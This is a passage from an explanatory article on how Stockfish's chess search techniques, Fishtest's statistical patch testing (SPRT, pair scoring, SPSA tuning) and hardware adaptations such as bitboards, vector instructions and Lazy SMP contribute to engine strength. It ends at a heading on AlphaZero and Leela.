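Stockfish's developers have measured their search techniques by switching them off one at a time and playing the weakened engine against the normal one. In 2018, Joost VandeVondele ran 60,000 fast games for each technique, with an error of about 1.8 Elo (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, 2018). A repeat about a year and a half later used 20,000 games per technique, with an error of 3 Elo (Next Chess Move, *Update Elo estimates for terms in search*). Another repeat in December 2021 used the same number of games, with an error of 1.8 Elo (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20211221-1247*, 2021). In both repeats, each side had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move.

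| Technique | Elo lost without it, 2018 | Late 2019 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-move pruning | – | 40 | 22 |
| Futility pruning of a whole node | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| Skipping moves near the end of a line | 170 | 200 | 98 |
| Late move reductions | – | – | 98 |
| Singular extensions | 60 | – | 58 |
| Razoring | 2 | – | – |

The third row includes futility pruning of individual moves and a rule that drops all remaining quiet moves after a certain number. Razoring sends a node with a very poor evaluation straight to a capture search.

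These values apply only to one engine at one time. The value of futility pruning of whole nodes rose from 30 to 50 Elo by late 2019, although only the margins in its code had changed. According to the note on the 2019 tests, the increase came from changes elsewhere in the search, and the value of futility pruning depended strongly on thinking time, while that of singular extensions did not. By December 2021, several values had fallen by about half. Stockfish had by then adopted a neural network and was drawing more of its games, either of which could have reduced the measured differences.

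Simpler engines gain more from the same techniques. In *Only alphabeta engine*, Laukkanen (2025) asked other programmers how strong an engine could become without any pruning that might miss a good move. Richard Delorme replied that this kind of pruning added about 450 Elo to his small engine, Dumb. Late move reductions added 259, null-move pruning 92 and four other techniques about 100 together. Razoring added 50 Elo to Dumb but only 2 to Stockfish in 2018, presumably because Stockfish's other pruning already dealt with most of the same nodes. In *Null Move Pruning gives worse results* (2023), Rasmus Althoff reported a gain of 54 Elo from null-move pruning over 6,000 games at ten seconds per game. The engine used late move reductions both with and without null-move pruning.

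This overlap means that switching off one technique at a time understates what they do together. When an engine loses one method of skipping bad moves, the others still skip many of them, but an engine with none of these methods has to search everything. For December 2021, the table's pruning and reduction rows add up to 243 Elo. In the thread that Laukkanen started, the developer of Cfish, a version of Stockfish written in C, described removing all the risky pruning and reductions at once. The result, which he named Cripplefish, was 800 Elo weaker. He didn't state the date or the test conditions, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large to come from conditions alone.

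He also argued that Deep Blue's designers couldn't have known how much they gave up by leaving out pruning, and that with a modern search the machine could probably have beaten Kasparov by a wide margin. The second claim is speculation, because Deep Blue had a different evaluation function and special hardware, and nobody has tested it with null moves.

### Effective branching factor

The effective branching factor summarises how quickly the work grows with depth. If a search visits N nodes to reach a depth of d plies, the factor b satisfies

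N = b^d, so d = log N / log b

A search of N nodes reaches a depth of about log N / log b plies, where b is the effective branching factor. With 100 million nodes, perfectly ordered alpha-beta, which has a factor of 5.9, reaches 8 / 0.771, or about 10 plies. A factor of 1.8 gives 8 / 0.255, or about 31 plies. Because depth is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the factor, a small reduction in a factor that is already low adds many plies.

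Stockfish's factor has fallen below 1.8. The next table gives the greatest depth each version completed within 100 million nodes. Stockfish's developers recorded the node counts in a single search from the starting position for each version.

| Version | Year | Nominal depth | Effective branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9 | 2018 | 28 | 1.92 |
| Stockfish 11 | 2020 | 30 | 1.83 |
| Stockfish 12 | 2020 | 33 | 1.75 |
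| Stockfish 14 | 2021 | 33 | 1.73 |
| Stockfish 15 | 2022 | 37 | 1.64 |
| Stockfish 16 | 2023 | 41 | 1.57 |
| Stockfish 17 | 2024 | 43 | 1.52 |

Stockfish 17 needed 102 million nodes to complete depth 44, which gives an effective branching factor of about 1.52. Using 1.52 instead of 1.8 in the example raises the depth from about 31 to about 44. Results from a single position are noisy, but the trend over seven versions is clear.

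The Chessprogramming Wiki gives a more common definition of the effective branching factor, the average ratio of the nodes searched in one iteration to those searched in the previous one. It produces lower values because each further ply multiplies the node count by a smaller factor. Between depths 24 and 44, an extra ply multiplied the total node count by an average of 1.40 for Stockfish 9 and 1.21 for Stockfish 17. Comparing published factors requires knowing which definition each one uses.

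### Why nominal depths are not comparable

A depth of 44 plies in Stockfish 17 doesn't mean the same thing as a depth of 12 in Deep Blue. Stockfish 17 completed depth 12 after 11,157 nodes. With 35 moves per position, even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search to 12 plies has to score about 3.7 billion final positions, so Stockfish can't have searched anything close to every 12-ply sequence. According to SPEC's description of *706.stockfish_r*, a processor benchmark based on Stockfish 15, the engine uses the stated depth as a base, extending interesting lines and cutting back or discarding doubtful ones. Some lines therefore end long before the stated depth and others go well past it.

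Nominal search depth is a misleading way to compare engines, as matches at equal depth show. Rebel 13's *Experiments* matched Stockfish 8 against ProDeo, an old-fashioned engine with a much less selective search. ProDeo scored 92.2 per cent when both searched to depth 4, 58.2 per cent at depth 9, 44.2 per cent at depth 10 and 30.0 per cent at depth 12. ProDeo is not strong by modern standards, and on the same site it scored only 52.5 per cent against Stockfish 11 when Stockfish started each game without a knight. It did so well at low depths because it examined far more of the possible moves at each ply, which also took far more computation.

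Cripplefish behaved the same way. In a post quoted in Laukkanen's thread, another engine programmer recalled a similar experiment in which the version without pruning was perhaps 200 Elo stronger than the normal engine at depth 10. The normal engine needed only two or three extra plies to win, and it could reach them in much less time.

A fall in branching factor doesn't by itself show that an engine has improved. Stockfish 10 needed 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to complete depth 49, partly because Stockfish 17 skips more of the tree at each nominal depth. A programmer could lower the factor further just by searching more moves to a reduced depth, but the engine might play worse. Only games with equal time can show whether a deeper but more selective search is better.

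### Old ideas and later ones

Several of the main techniques are older than Deep Blue's victory. The history heuristic dates from 1983 and singular extensions from 1988, and programs were already using simple futility pruning in the 1980s. Gordon Goetsch and Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, published experiments with the null move in 1990. Late move reductions also had forerunners. The Chessprogramming Wiki lists a related algorithm from 1989 by David Levy, David Broughton and Mark Taylor, and reports that programmers used various forms of reduction for years before the technique became popular in 2005, after the open-source engines Fruit and Glaurung adopted it.

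Continuation history and correction history came later. Engines also began to link techniques more closely, for example by adjusting reductions according to a move's history and futility margins according to past evaluation errors. Much of the progress after 1997 therefore came from making known ideas work together, with better rules for when to apply them and better parameter values.

It was hard to tell whether a search change helped without large tests. In 2007 Mark Lefler increased his engine's null-move reduction from three plies to four at greater depths. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Null Move Pruning Test Results* reports a gain of just over 50 Elo in 100 games, then about 20 in roughly 100 more against other opponents. With so few games, the margin of error is around 50 Elo either way, so neither result could show whether the change had helped. Stockfish's developers now test such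 changes over many thousands of games, and they still find changes to make to the oldest techniques. A July 2026 patch, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026), increased the null-move reduction in positions that are already overwhelmingly favourable.

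## Fishtest: how small improvements are tested and kept

Stockfish's developers test a change by playing the changed engine against the current one and counting the points. Since 2013 they have done this on Fishtest, a network of computers lent by volunteers. They need the games because they can't tell from reading a change whether it makes the engine stronger. A program can check that an engine's moves are legal but not its strategy, because nobody knows the correct move, as a speaker quoted in Chess for All Ages' *Chess Engines* (2015) pointed out.

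### Why small gains need so many games

Suppose two nearly equal engines draw half of their games. A win or a loss differs from the average score by half a point and a draw by nothing, so the variance of one game is ½ × ¼ = 0.125. Over N independent games, the standard error of the average score is √(0.125/N). A gain of 2 Elo raises the expected score by only 0.00288, from 50 to about 50.3 per cent. For that gain to equal two standard errors,

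N = 0.125 × (2 / 0.00288)² ≈ 60,000

| Gain in Elo | Games needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 240,000 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. A programmer who adds late move reductions to a simple engine can see the benefit in an afternoon. Stockfish already has all the big known improvements, and most of its new ones are worth one or two Elo at best. At about three minutes per game, a PC playing four games at once would need a month to play 60,000 games.

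Before Fishtest, only one developer, Marco Costalba, ran the tests. Gary Linscott, who built Fishtest, announced it in the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*. He asked for volunteers with at least four spare processor cores, because the system's bugs were easier to find with a few large machines. In the same thread, another contributor, lucasart, called testing "a real bottleneck" and thought it was still the bottleneck after Fishtest, though a less serious one.

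### The path of a patch

A developer edits a copy of Stockfish and submits it through Fishtest's website. According to Stockfish's guide, *Creating my first test*, each test should contain one idea and as little new code as possible. The developer also supplies a signature, the number of nodes the changed engine visits on a fixed set of positions. Each volunteer's machine can use this number to confirm that it has built the right program.

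Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* says that a small program on each of those machines, called a worker, downloads a set of opening positions, a match manager and the source code of both versions, then compiles the engines and starts a batch of games. Costalba's *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework* adds that before the games start, the worker measures the computer's speed and adjusts the clocks to match, so that results from different machines are comparable. The worker reports back every eight games. Fishtest also compares each worker's results with the others', using a chi-squared test, to catch faulty machines.

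A patch first has to pass a test at a short time control, with 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. If it passes, the developer submits it again at a long time control of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. A long game takes six times as much computing, so rejecting bad ideas in short games saves a lot of it. After the long test, the maintainers review the code, and they can still refuse a patch that adds too much complexity for its benefit.

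Patches that only make the code faster usually go through the same tests if they are at all complicated. According to the guide, a speed-up of 1 per cent passes 85 per cent of the time. Developers may also test two small changes together if both narrowly failed, but no more than two, since each has already failed once.

### Scoring games in pairs

Fishtest scores the two games of each pair together, so the new version can get 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. If White wins both games, the pair counts as a tie. Counting the games separately would record a win and a loss, which looks like random variation.

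The two results in a pair are therefore not independent. Michel reported in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* that the correlation in Fishtest's games was "real and quite strong". An earlier post, *Properties of unbalanced openings using Bayeselo model*, had predicted that pair scoring would shorten matches significantly only once more than 60 per cent of engine games from balanced openings ended in draws. Top engines now draw well over 60 per cent of such games. In the test worked through below, pair scoring halves the variance, and so the number of games needed.

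Fishtest also measures gains in normalized Elo, which compares the lead with the amount of random variation. If s is the average score per game and σ is its standard deviation, calculated from the pairs, then

normalized Elo = 347.4 × (s − ½) / σ

With balanced openings and no draws, σ is ½ and a small lead has the same value in normalized and ordinary Elo. Draws and pair scoring reduce σ and so increase the normalized figure. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that normalized Elo is used because the expected length of a test then depends only on the gain it is designed to detect, not on the draw rate or the openings. In ordinary Elo, a new set of openings would change how long every test takes.

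### When to stop a test

Fishtest uses the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which lets it check the score repeatedly during a match while limiting the chance of a wrong decision. A test of fixed length would waste games. If a patch is clearly bad after 20,000 games, playing another 200,000 is pointless. Stopping whenever the score looks good would be worse, because even a worthless patch will look good at some point if the match goes on long enough.

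The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the patch gains exactly 0 Elo or exactly 2. After each batch, Fishtest calculates how many times more probable the results are if the gain is 2 than if it is 0. The logarithm of that number is the log-likelihood ratio, or LLR. In a match without draws, each win would add 0.00574 to the LLR and each loss would subtract 0.00577. The patch would need about 540 more wins than losses to pass after 10,000 games, and about 800 more to pass after 100,000.

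The stopping bounds follow from the error rates. If a patch worth 0 should pass only 5 per cent of the time, and a patch worth 2 should fail only 5 per cent of the time, the bounds are

± ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ± ln 19 ≈ ± 2.94

The patch passes when the LLR reaches +2.94 and fails at −2.94. In other words, the test continues until the results are 19 times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Real games include draws, and nobody knows σ in advance, so Fishtest estimates it from the games as they come in. With N games, a measured gain of n and hypotheses of n₀ and n₁, all in normalized Elo, the ratio is approximately

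LLR ≈ N × (n₁ − n₀) × (n − (n₀ + n₁)/2) / 120,700

where 120,700 is the square of 347.4. The LLR rises as long as the measured gain is above the midpoint of the two hypotheses.

Stockfish's current hypotheses are Elo gains of 0 and 2 in short games and 0.5 and 2.5 in long ones, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. Weaker engines use hypotheses that are further apart, such as 0 and 10, because their programmers are looking for larger gains. Michel noted in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 − elo0) difference* that the expected length of a test is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the hypotheses. A test with hypotheses five times closer together therefore takes 25 times as many games on average.

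The standard formulas for the SPRT give the chances below, if a patch is worth the same in short and long games.

| True gain, normalized Elo | Passes the short test | Average games in the short test | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | 88,000 | almost never |
| 0 | 5% | 160,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 262,000 | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 160,000 | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 88,000 | 98.5% |

A match of fixed length with the same error rates would need about 327,000 games, twice as many as the SPRT needs for a patch worth 0 or 2 normalized Elo. A worthless patch passes both tests only about once in 1,700 attempts, so even developers who try many variations of a bad idea will rarely get it into the engine. But Fishtest also rejects most patches worth 1 normalized Elo, although they are real improvements.

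Patches that remove code face an easier test, with hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25, because simpler code is worth having even if the engine plays no better. By the same formulas, a removal that doesn't change the engine's strength passes both tests about 81 per cent of the time, and one that loses 1 normalized Elo passes about 10 per cent of the time. These small losses could add up, so the developers also play longer regression tests against an earlier release. The August 2020 tests, run on one core and on eight, had 40,000 games each, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki.

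### One test from start to finish

In December 2025 Stefan Geschwentner proposed a change to late move reductions. It would reduce the search further at nodes where the engine expects no move to be good enough for a cut-off, by an amount that depends on depth. The first three rows and the last row of this table come from the change's two test logs, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025).

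| | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 141,120 | 66,576 |
| Wins, losses, draws | 36,860, 36,390, 67,870 | 17,078, 16,700, 32,798 |
| Pairs scoring 0, ½, 1, 1½, 2 | 470, 16,441, 36,314, 16,819, 516 | 45, 7,093, 18,628, 7,483, 39 |
| Gain in ordinary Elo | 1.16 | 1.97 |
| Standard deviation per game | 0.257 | 0.237 |
| Gain in normalized Elo | 2.254 | 4.169 |
| LLR | 2.93 | 2.94 |

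In the short test of 141,120 games, the new version won 470 more games than it lost. Its average score was therefore above ½ by 470 / (2 × 141,120), or 0.001665, which corresponds to a gain of 1.16 Elo.

The standard deviation comes from the pairs. In 986 of them, one version won both games, so the average score per game was ½ away from the middle. In another 33,260 it was ¼ away, and the remaining 36,314 pairs were tied. The variance of a pair's average is

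(986 × ¼ + 33,260 × 1/16) / 70,560 = 0.0330

A single game has twice that variance, 0.0659, and the square root is 0.257. Had Fishtest treated the games as independent, the variance would have been 0.130. Dividing 0.001665 by 0.257 and multiplying by 347.4 gives a normalized gain of about 2.25, and the formula for the LLR then gives

141,120 × 2 × (2.254 − 1) / 120,700 = 2.93

This matches the log. Fishtest counted the test as a pass although the printed bound is 2.94, presumably because it allows for the last batch carrying the total past the bound. The same calculation for the long test gives 2.94.

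With σ at 0.257, a normalized gain of 2 is only about 1 ordinary Elo, so the improvements Fishtest looks for are even smaller than the figures in its hypotheses. The measured gains are also imprecise, because the SPRT is designed to decide whether to keep a patch, not to measure its gain. The 95 per cent margins are about 0.9 Elo for the short test and 1.2 for the long one, and since a test ends when the results happen to look good, a passing patch's measured gain tends to be too high. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, an engine programmer's guide, warns readers not to treat such figures as accurate.

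### Tuning many numbers at once

Stockfish contains many numbers that programmers can tune, such as the margins for futility pruning. Fishtest adjusts them automatically with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), because testing each possible value as a separate patch would take far too many games.

Suppose a margin is currently 100. Fishtest plays two games between a version that uses 110 and a version that uses 90. If the 110 version wins one game and draws the other, the margin moves up by a tiny amount, perhaps to 100.02. Then Fishtest plays two more games around the new value. A single result is almost pure luck, but over tens of thousands of games the luck largely cancels out and the margin drifts towards better values. The rule for each step is

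```
value = value + c * r * (wins - losses)

c = c0 / (1 + k)^gamma
a = a0 / (A + 1 + k)^alpha
r = a / c^2
```

Here `c` is the distance tried on each side (10 in the example), `r` controls how far the value moves, and `k` is the number of steps already taken. The other symbols are constants that determine how quickly the steps shrink, so that the value can move further at the start and settles by the end.

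SPSA can change every number in the same two games, moving each up or down at random, so tuning fifty numbers needs no more games per step than tuning one. But when many numbers change at once, each has less influence on the result. The Stockfish guide warns that tuning many numbers together produces random changes, and that numbers the engine rarely uses may hardly move. Like any other patch, the tuned numbers have to pass the SPRT before they go into the engine.

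### The size of the network and the cost of a patch

In autumn 2013, 44 people were lending computers to Fishtest, according to *Open source platform to improve fuego or pachi*, a Go forum post by mohzus (2013), who wanted a similar network for Go programs. A few years later, long tests typically ran on 400 to 600 cores, according to a contributor to *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*. By the release of Stockfish 16 in 2023, the Stockfish team could run tests on tens of thousands of cores.

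According to the Fishtest FAQ, four short games take about two minutes on one core, and four long games take about 12 minutes. Testing Geschwentner's patch therefore took about 4,500 core-hours, or half a year on a single core. With no other tests running, 500 cores would finish in nine hours and 10,000 cores in less than half an hour. In practice, many tests share the machines. The creation times in the test identifiers suggest that the short test started on 22 December and the long one on 24 December. The patch went into Stockfish on 28 December.

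At these rates, 10,000 cores can play almost 29 million short games a day, enough to test about 180 worthless patches at an average of 160,000 games each. Few engine teams could afford that much computing power on their own.

### The first year

Stockfish is often said to have gained 120 Elo in its first twelve months on Fishtest. Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* provides data to check this. He played monthly versions of Stockfish against one another at one minute per game plus a tenth of a second per move, with 5,600 games for each version and margins of error of 6 to 8 Elo.

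| Twelve months to | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|
| February 2014 | 216 |
| February 2015 | 84 |
| February 2016 | 80 |
| February 2017 | 90 |

The first-year gain of 216 points was much larger than the claimed 120, but all of Hair's opponents were versions of Stockfish, which exaggerates differences. If the exaggeration was the same as between Stockfish 3 and 13, where the gap on the CCRL list was 60 per cent of the gap in self-play, the 216 points would be worth about 130 against other engines, which is close to the claim. One contributor to the thread thought 80 Elo a year was more realistic, and that figure fits the next two years well.

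Hair's results also include development versions from just before Fishtest. Those from December 2012 and January 2013 were 32 and 19 points weaker than the preceding release, Stockfish 2.3.1. Months of work had made the engine worse, and the developers played too few test games to have much chance of noticing. This is good evidence that too little testing was holding Stockfish back, although Fishtest also made it easier for new people to contribute ideas. Another contributor to the thread noted that two commercial rivals, Komodo and Houdini, had improved almost as fast over the same years. He credited competent testing in general, which by then was available outside Fishtest too.

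### Whether the gains carry over

Fishtest keeps changes that help Stockfish beat its previous version in fast games. Some of these changes might not help in slow games, or might help only against opponents that play like Stockfish.

The long test is the main protection against changes that help only in fast games. Geschwentner's patch did slightly better in the long test than in the short one, though the margins of error overlap. Fishtest is worse at finding changes that help only in slow games, because they fail the short test and never reach the long one. The guide therefore allows developers who expect such an effect to test with three minutes per side, or with one minute on eight cores.

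Developers have also tuned and tested Stockfish's parameters directly at very long time controls. One set of values, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026), passed two of these tests with leads of about 4 and 3 Elo. Another set, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), led by about 1.4 and 2.4 Elo. Pohl's independent matches, with 30 minutes per side, also show gains of around 30 Elo from each recent release to the next. Together, these results are strong evidence that the gains persist in longer games, even if they shrink somewhat.

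Testing against other engines would be more realistic but would take many more games. If an improvement gains only 60 per cent as much against them as in self-play, detecting it takes nearly three times as many games, assuming similar random variation. Self-play is a reasonable compromise as long as most of each gain carries over. In *Diary STC rating list*, a Stockfish version from January 2026 scored 64 per cent over 27,000 games and beat all nine opponents, eight of them other engines.

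Those eight engines, however, all search in much the same way as Stockfish. Leela is built differently, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions of Leela with the paper's new network design beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. A tournament has too few games to show that self-play testing left Stockfish with a particular weakness. But if two versions of Stockfish misjudge a position in the same way, a match between them will rarely reveal the error. When Costalba announced Fishtest in 2013, he listed regression tests against many engines as a feature, but matches against Stockfish still decide whether a patch is accepted.

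## Adapting engines to faster and more parallel processors

A higher clock speed helps every chess engine, but programmers had to rewrite parts of their engines to benefit from other improvements in processors since the late 1990s. Newer processors handle more bits at a time, apply one instruction to many numbers at once and have many cores.

### Bitboards

A chessboard has 64 squares, and a modern processor works on 64 bits at a time. Engines therefore store positions as bitboards, 64-bit numbers in which each bit represents a square. One bitboard marks the white pawns, another the white knights, and so on.

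Østensen (2016), in *A Complete Chess Engine Parallelized Using Lazy SMP*, shows how an engine finds the moves of the knight on b1 at the start of a game. It looks up a ready-made bitboard of the squares a knight can reach from b1, then combines it with a bitboard of the squares that contain no white piece. The AND operation keeps only the bits that are 1 in both. The table shows the bits for four of the 64 squares:

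| Bitboard | a3 | b3 | c3 | d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares a knight can reach from b1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squares without a white piece | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result of AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A white knight on b1 can move to a3 or c3, but not to d2 if a white pawn stands there. A program that stores the board as a list of squares has to check the knight's eight possible jumps one by one. With bitboards, which use one bit for each square, a 64-bit processor checks them all in a single operation. A 32-bit processor, the usual kind in PCs when Deep Blue played Kasparov, has to process each bitboard in two halves.

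Moves for rooks, bishops and queens are harder to generate because other pieces can block them. For a rook, the engine takes a bitboard of the pieces on the rook's rank and file, multiplies it by a constant and uses part of the result to look up the rook's moves in a table. Programmers find suitable constants in advance by trial and error. Bitboards are less convenient for finding which piece stands on a given square, so Østensen recommends also keeping an ordinary list of squares.

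### Vector instructions

Since 2020, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network. Most of that work consists of multiplying numbers by fixed weights and adding the products, which vector instructions do for many numbers at once. An instruction can process more numbers if they are smaller, because a 256-bit register holds eight 32-bit numbers or thirty-two 8-bit numbers. According to SPEC, most of the computation in its version of Stockfish uses low-precision fixed-point arithmetic, which stores values as small whole numbers.

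Rounding to 8-bit numbers does little harm. In the forum thread *Basic NNUE questions*, one programmer put the resulting error in Stockfish at about a tenth of a pawn for ordinary evaluations. The time saved depends on the processor. WikiChip's *Instruction Set Architecture* explains that processors with the first version of AVX-512, a set of 512-bit vector instructions, needed three instructions to multiply 8-bit values and add the products to a running total. Intel's later VNNI extension combines the three into one. But the programming guide *Quant and AVX* warns against assuming that 8-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 32-bit.

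The programmers in the forum thread disagreed about whether 8-bit numbers were worth using. One had found them only about 10 per cent faster than 16-bit numbers and preferred the more accurate 16-bit version. Another replied that, leaving aside memory access, 8-bit numbers allow about 1.2 times as many multiplications per instruction without VNNI and twice as many with it. If so, the benefit depends on the processor, and both programmers could be right.

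A neural engine can run slowly where vector instructions are missing. Lichess, a free chess website, tried to run Stockfish 12 in players' web browsers, but browsers at the time gave programs no access to these instructions, and the engine was very slow. Experimental vector support made it faster, but not fast enough, and Lichess suspected that a bug was part of the cause. Stockfish users long had to choose the right download for their processor. Stockfish 19 detects the processor's features and runs the matching code.

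### Dividing the search among threads

Evaluation is easy to speed up with vector instructions because its multiplications don't depend on one another. To use several cores, an engine runs several threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time. Alpha-beta search is harder to divide among threads because the result for one move determines how much of the next move's search the engine can skip. According to *Othello is Solved* (2023), simply splitting the work among processors gains little.

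The example with White's moves A, B and C from the first section shows the problem. If each position takes one unit of time to score, a single thread that searches A first needs six units, because it has to score only six of the nine positions.

| Method | Positions scored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One thread | 6 | 6 |
| One thread, three times as fast | 6 | 2 |
| Three threads, which start A, B and C together | 9 | 3 |
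| Three threads, with B and C waiting for A | 6 | 5 |

If the three threads start together, those searching B and C don't yet have the +1 that A guarantees, so they score three positions that a single thread would have skipped. If they wait for A's result, they avoid this extra work but spend most of the time idle. Both methods are slower than one thread running at three times the speed.

The older parallel schemes make threads wait, but are designed to keep the waits short. In principal variation splitting, which Campbell developed with Tony Marsland before his work on Deep Blue, one thread follows the first move at each node down to the end of the line. On the way back up, the threads share out the remaining moves at each node. Some moves take much longer to search than others, so threads that finish early sit idle. The Young Brothers Wait Concept, from 1991, extends this rule to the whole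 tree, so idle threads can take over the remaining moves at any node once a thread has finished the first. Robert Hyatt's team kept processors busier still with dynamic tree splitting, but according to Østensen the method was so complex that even Hyatt's later engine, Crafty, lacked the full version.

Deep Blue also divided the search tree among its processors. Hsu describes a 12-ply search in which one general processor searched the first four plies, all 30 searched the next four, and the chess chips searched the last four.

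### Lazy SMP

In Lazy SMP (symmetric multiprocessing), all threads search from the same root position and share a hash table, rather than dividing the tree among themselves. When a thread reaches a position that another has already searched deeply enough, it uses the result from the table. Threads don't wait for one another, but two can search the same position at the same time and duplicate work.

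The threads therefore need to differ a little. When Østensen's engine runs eight threads, four search one ply beyond the current depth, two search two plies beyond it, one searches three and one searches four. Each thread also keeps its own history table, so the threads try moves in slightly different orders. Daniel Homan, who first described the method in a computer chess forum, was surprised that such a simple program ran about 1.6 times as fast on four cores.

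The order in which threads fill the table varies from run to run, so the same engine can choose different moves in the same position. SPEC runs its Stockfish benchmark on a single thread for this reason.

Stockfish's developers replaced Young Brothers Wait with Lazy SMP on 20 October 2015 and released the change in Stockfish 7 in January 2016. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20151020-0458* (2015) reproduces the results of matches between the two methods. The Elo figures for three and seven threads are calculated from the wins and losses in those matches.

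| Threads | Games | Lead of Lazy SMP in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40,232 short | −2 |
| 3 | 28,186 long | 1 |
| 7 | 3,607 short | 14 |
| 7 | 4,235 long | 12 |
| 20 | 2,069 long | 45 |
| 20 | 2,275 at 120 seconds | 28 |

The note with the patch describes all the tests with three and seven threads as checks that the engine had not become weaker, but the short test with three threads failed, with an LLR of −2.95. The developers accepted the patch anyway because it did much better with many threads. It made almost no difference on a typical PC of the time.

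### What extra threads are worth

Østensen measured how his engine's speed changed with the number of threads by searching 1,000 positions to a depth of nine plies. All figures in the table are relative to one thread.

| Threads | Nodes per second | Nodes needed to reach depth 9 | Speed in reaching depth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

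The last column is the second divided by the third. Four threads visited four times as many nodes per second, but the search needed twice as many nodes, so it reached the same depth only twice as fast. This speedup probably understates the benefit of using more threads, because some threads search beyond depth nine and leave useful results in the hash table, so matches are a better test.

Stockfish's developers played 1,000 long games between eight threads and one, and eight threads won by 179 Elo. Giving a single thread eight times as long gained 218 Elo. The developers call this 82 per cent efficiency, which compares the two Elo gains. If each of the three doublings of time was worth the same 73 Elo, 179 Elo corresponds to about 2.5 doublings, so eight threads played like one thread running about 5.5 times as fast. The result was nearly the same in short games, where eight threads beat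 one by 327 Elo but lost by 66 to one thread with eight times as long. In the forum thread *SMP SF Formula*, Uski points out that the long-game results date from before Stockfish had a neural network.

The developers later tested larger numbers of threads by limiting the nodes each side could search. At the highest limit they tried, 64 threads had to search about twice as many nodes as one thread to play equally well. If 64 threads search 64 times as many nodes per second, they therefore play as well as one thread running 32 times as fast. That is five doublings of speed from six doublings of threads, so each doubling of threads gave about 83 per cent of a doubling of speed, almost the same share as in the matches with eight threads.

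The waste shrinks as searches get longer. The developers fitted a curve to their results and estimated that, in major computer tournaments, engines using more than 300 threads would be at least 80 per cent efficient, this time measured in speed. They called the extrapolation "a leap of faith". These tournaments allow over a thousand times as many nodes per game as their largest test.

### Memory and the largest machines

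The estimate for 300 threads also assumes that the number of nodes per second keeps rising as threads are added. On large machines, this takes further programming because the cores compete for access to memory. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small but much faster than main memory. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260110-1446* (2026) describes a patch that changed which Stockfish threads share history tables, to match how cores share caches. On one server processor, an AMD EPYC 9755, the patch raised the speed by 25 per cent, from 183 to 229 million nodes per second. The developers called this an extreme case and said the default behaviour on many other machines would not change.

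Some large machines have several banks of memory, each close to some of the cores. Stockfish keeps a copy of the network's weights in each bank it uses, so that threads don't have to fetch them from a distant one. Until a patch in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240803-0741* (2024), it also made copies in banks it wasn't using, so a search with one thread could store the weights eight times.

Stockfish 18 lets separate processes with identical weights share one copy in memory. Previously, each process loaded its own copy, so a server that played or analysed many games at once, with a process for each, held many duplicates. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251102-1504* (2025), sharing saves memory and makes each process faster, because more of the weights stay in the cache. A user who runs only one process gains nothing, but the change speeds up Fishtest, the system developers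 use to test patches.

Some of these improvements are tiny. A patch in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0946* (2026) made Stockfish 0.5 per cent faster by letting Linux store the shared weights in larger blocks of memory. The developers had earlier estimated that each 1 per cent of speed adds about 2.1 Elo in short games and 1.4 in long ones, so the patch would add about 1 Elo. Users get the speedup only if they enable a system setting that is off by default on some systems, including Ubuntu.

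According to the announcement of Stockfish 18, the engine can search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. The ratio of 2.5 is a very poor guide to their relative strength, because Deep Blue searched and evaluated positions very differently. According to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, nodes per second is a guide to strength only within a single version of the engine.

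Deep Blue's speed also depended on its software. Hsu estimated that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster on the same hardware, or 400 to 800 million positions per second. The team improved the machine's chess knowledge instead.

### Software that needs new hardware

Gains of this kind are hard to attribute to software or hardware. Suppose someone replaces a machine that runs three threads with one that runs 20, and also switches from the old parallel search to Lazy SMP. In long games, the software change adds about 1 Elo if it is made before the hardware change and 45 Elo if it is made after. The final strength is the same, but the order determines whether about 44 Elo count as progress in hardware or in software. Those points depend on both changes, and measuring them requires testing the old and new programs on both the old and new machines.

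The same problem affects SSDF's largest jump, in 2008. The old test computer had a single-core, 32-bit Athlon, and the new one had a 64-bit processor with four cores. A program needed 64-bit code and a parallel search to get the full benefit, so an average program's gain on the new machine may understate how much the hardware helped Deep Rybka 3, which could use all four cores.

CCRL's testers adjust the thinking time to the speed of the computer, but this doesn't entirely separate software gains from hardware gains. A new processor may run one engine twice as fast and another, which has code for the processor's vector instructions, three times as fast. If the testers halve the time for both, the second engine still gets 1.5 times as much computation as it would on the old machine, and the extra strength appears in the rating list as an improvement in software.

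## AlphaZero, Leela and search guided by large networks

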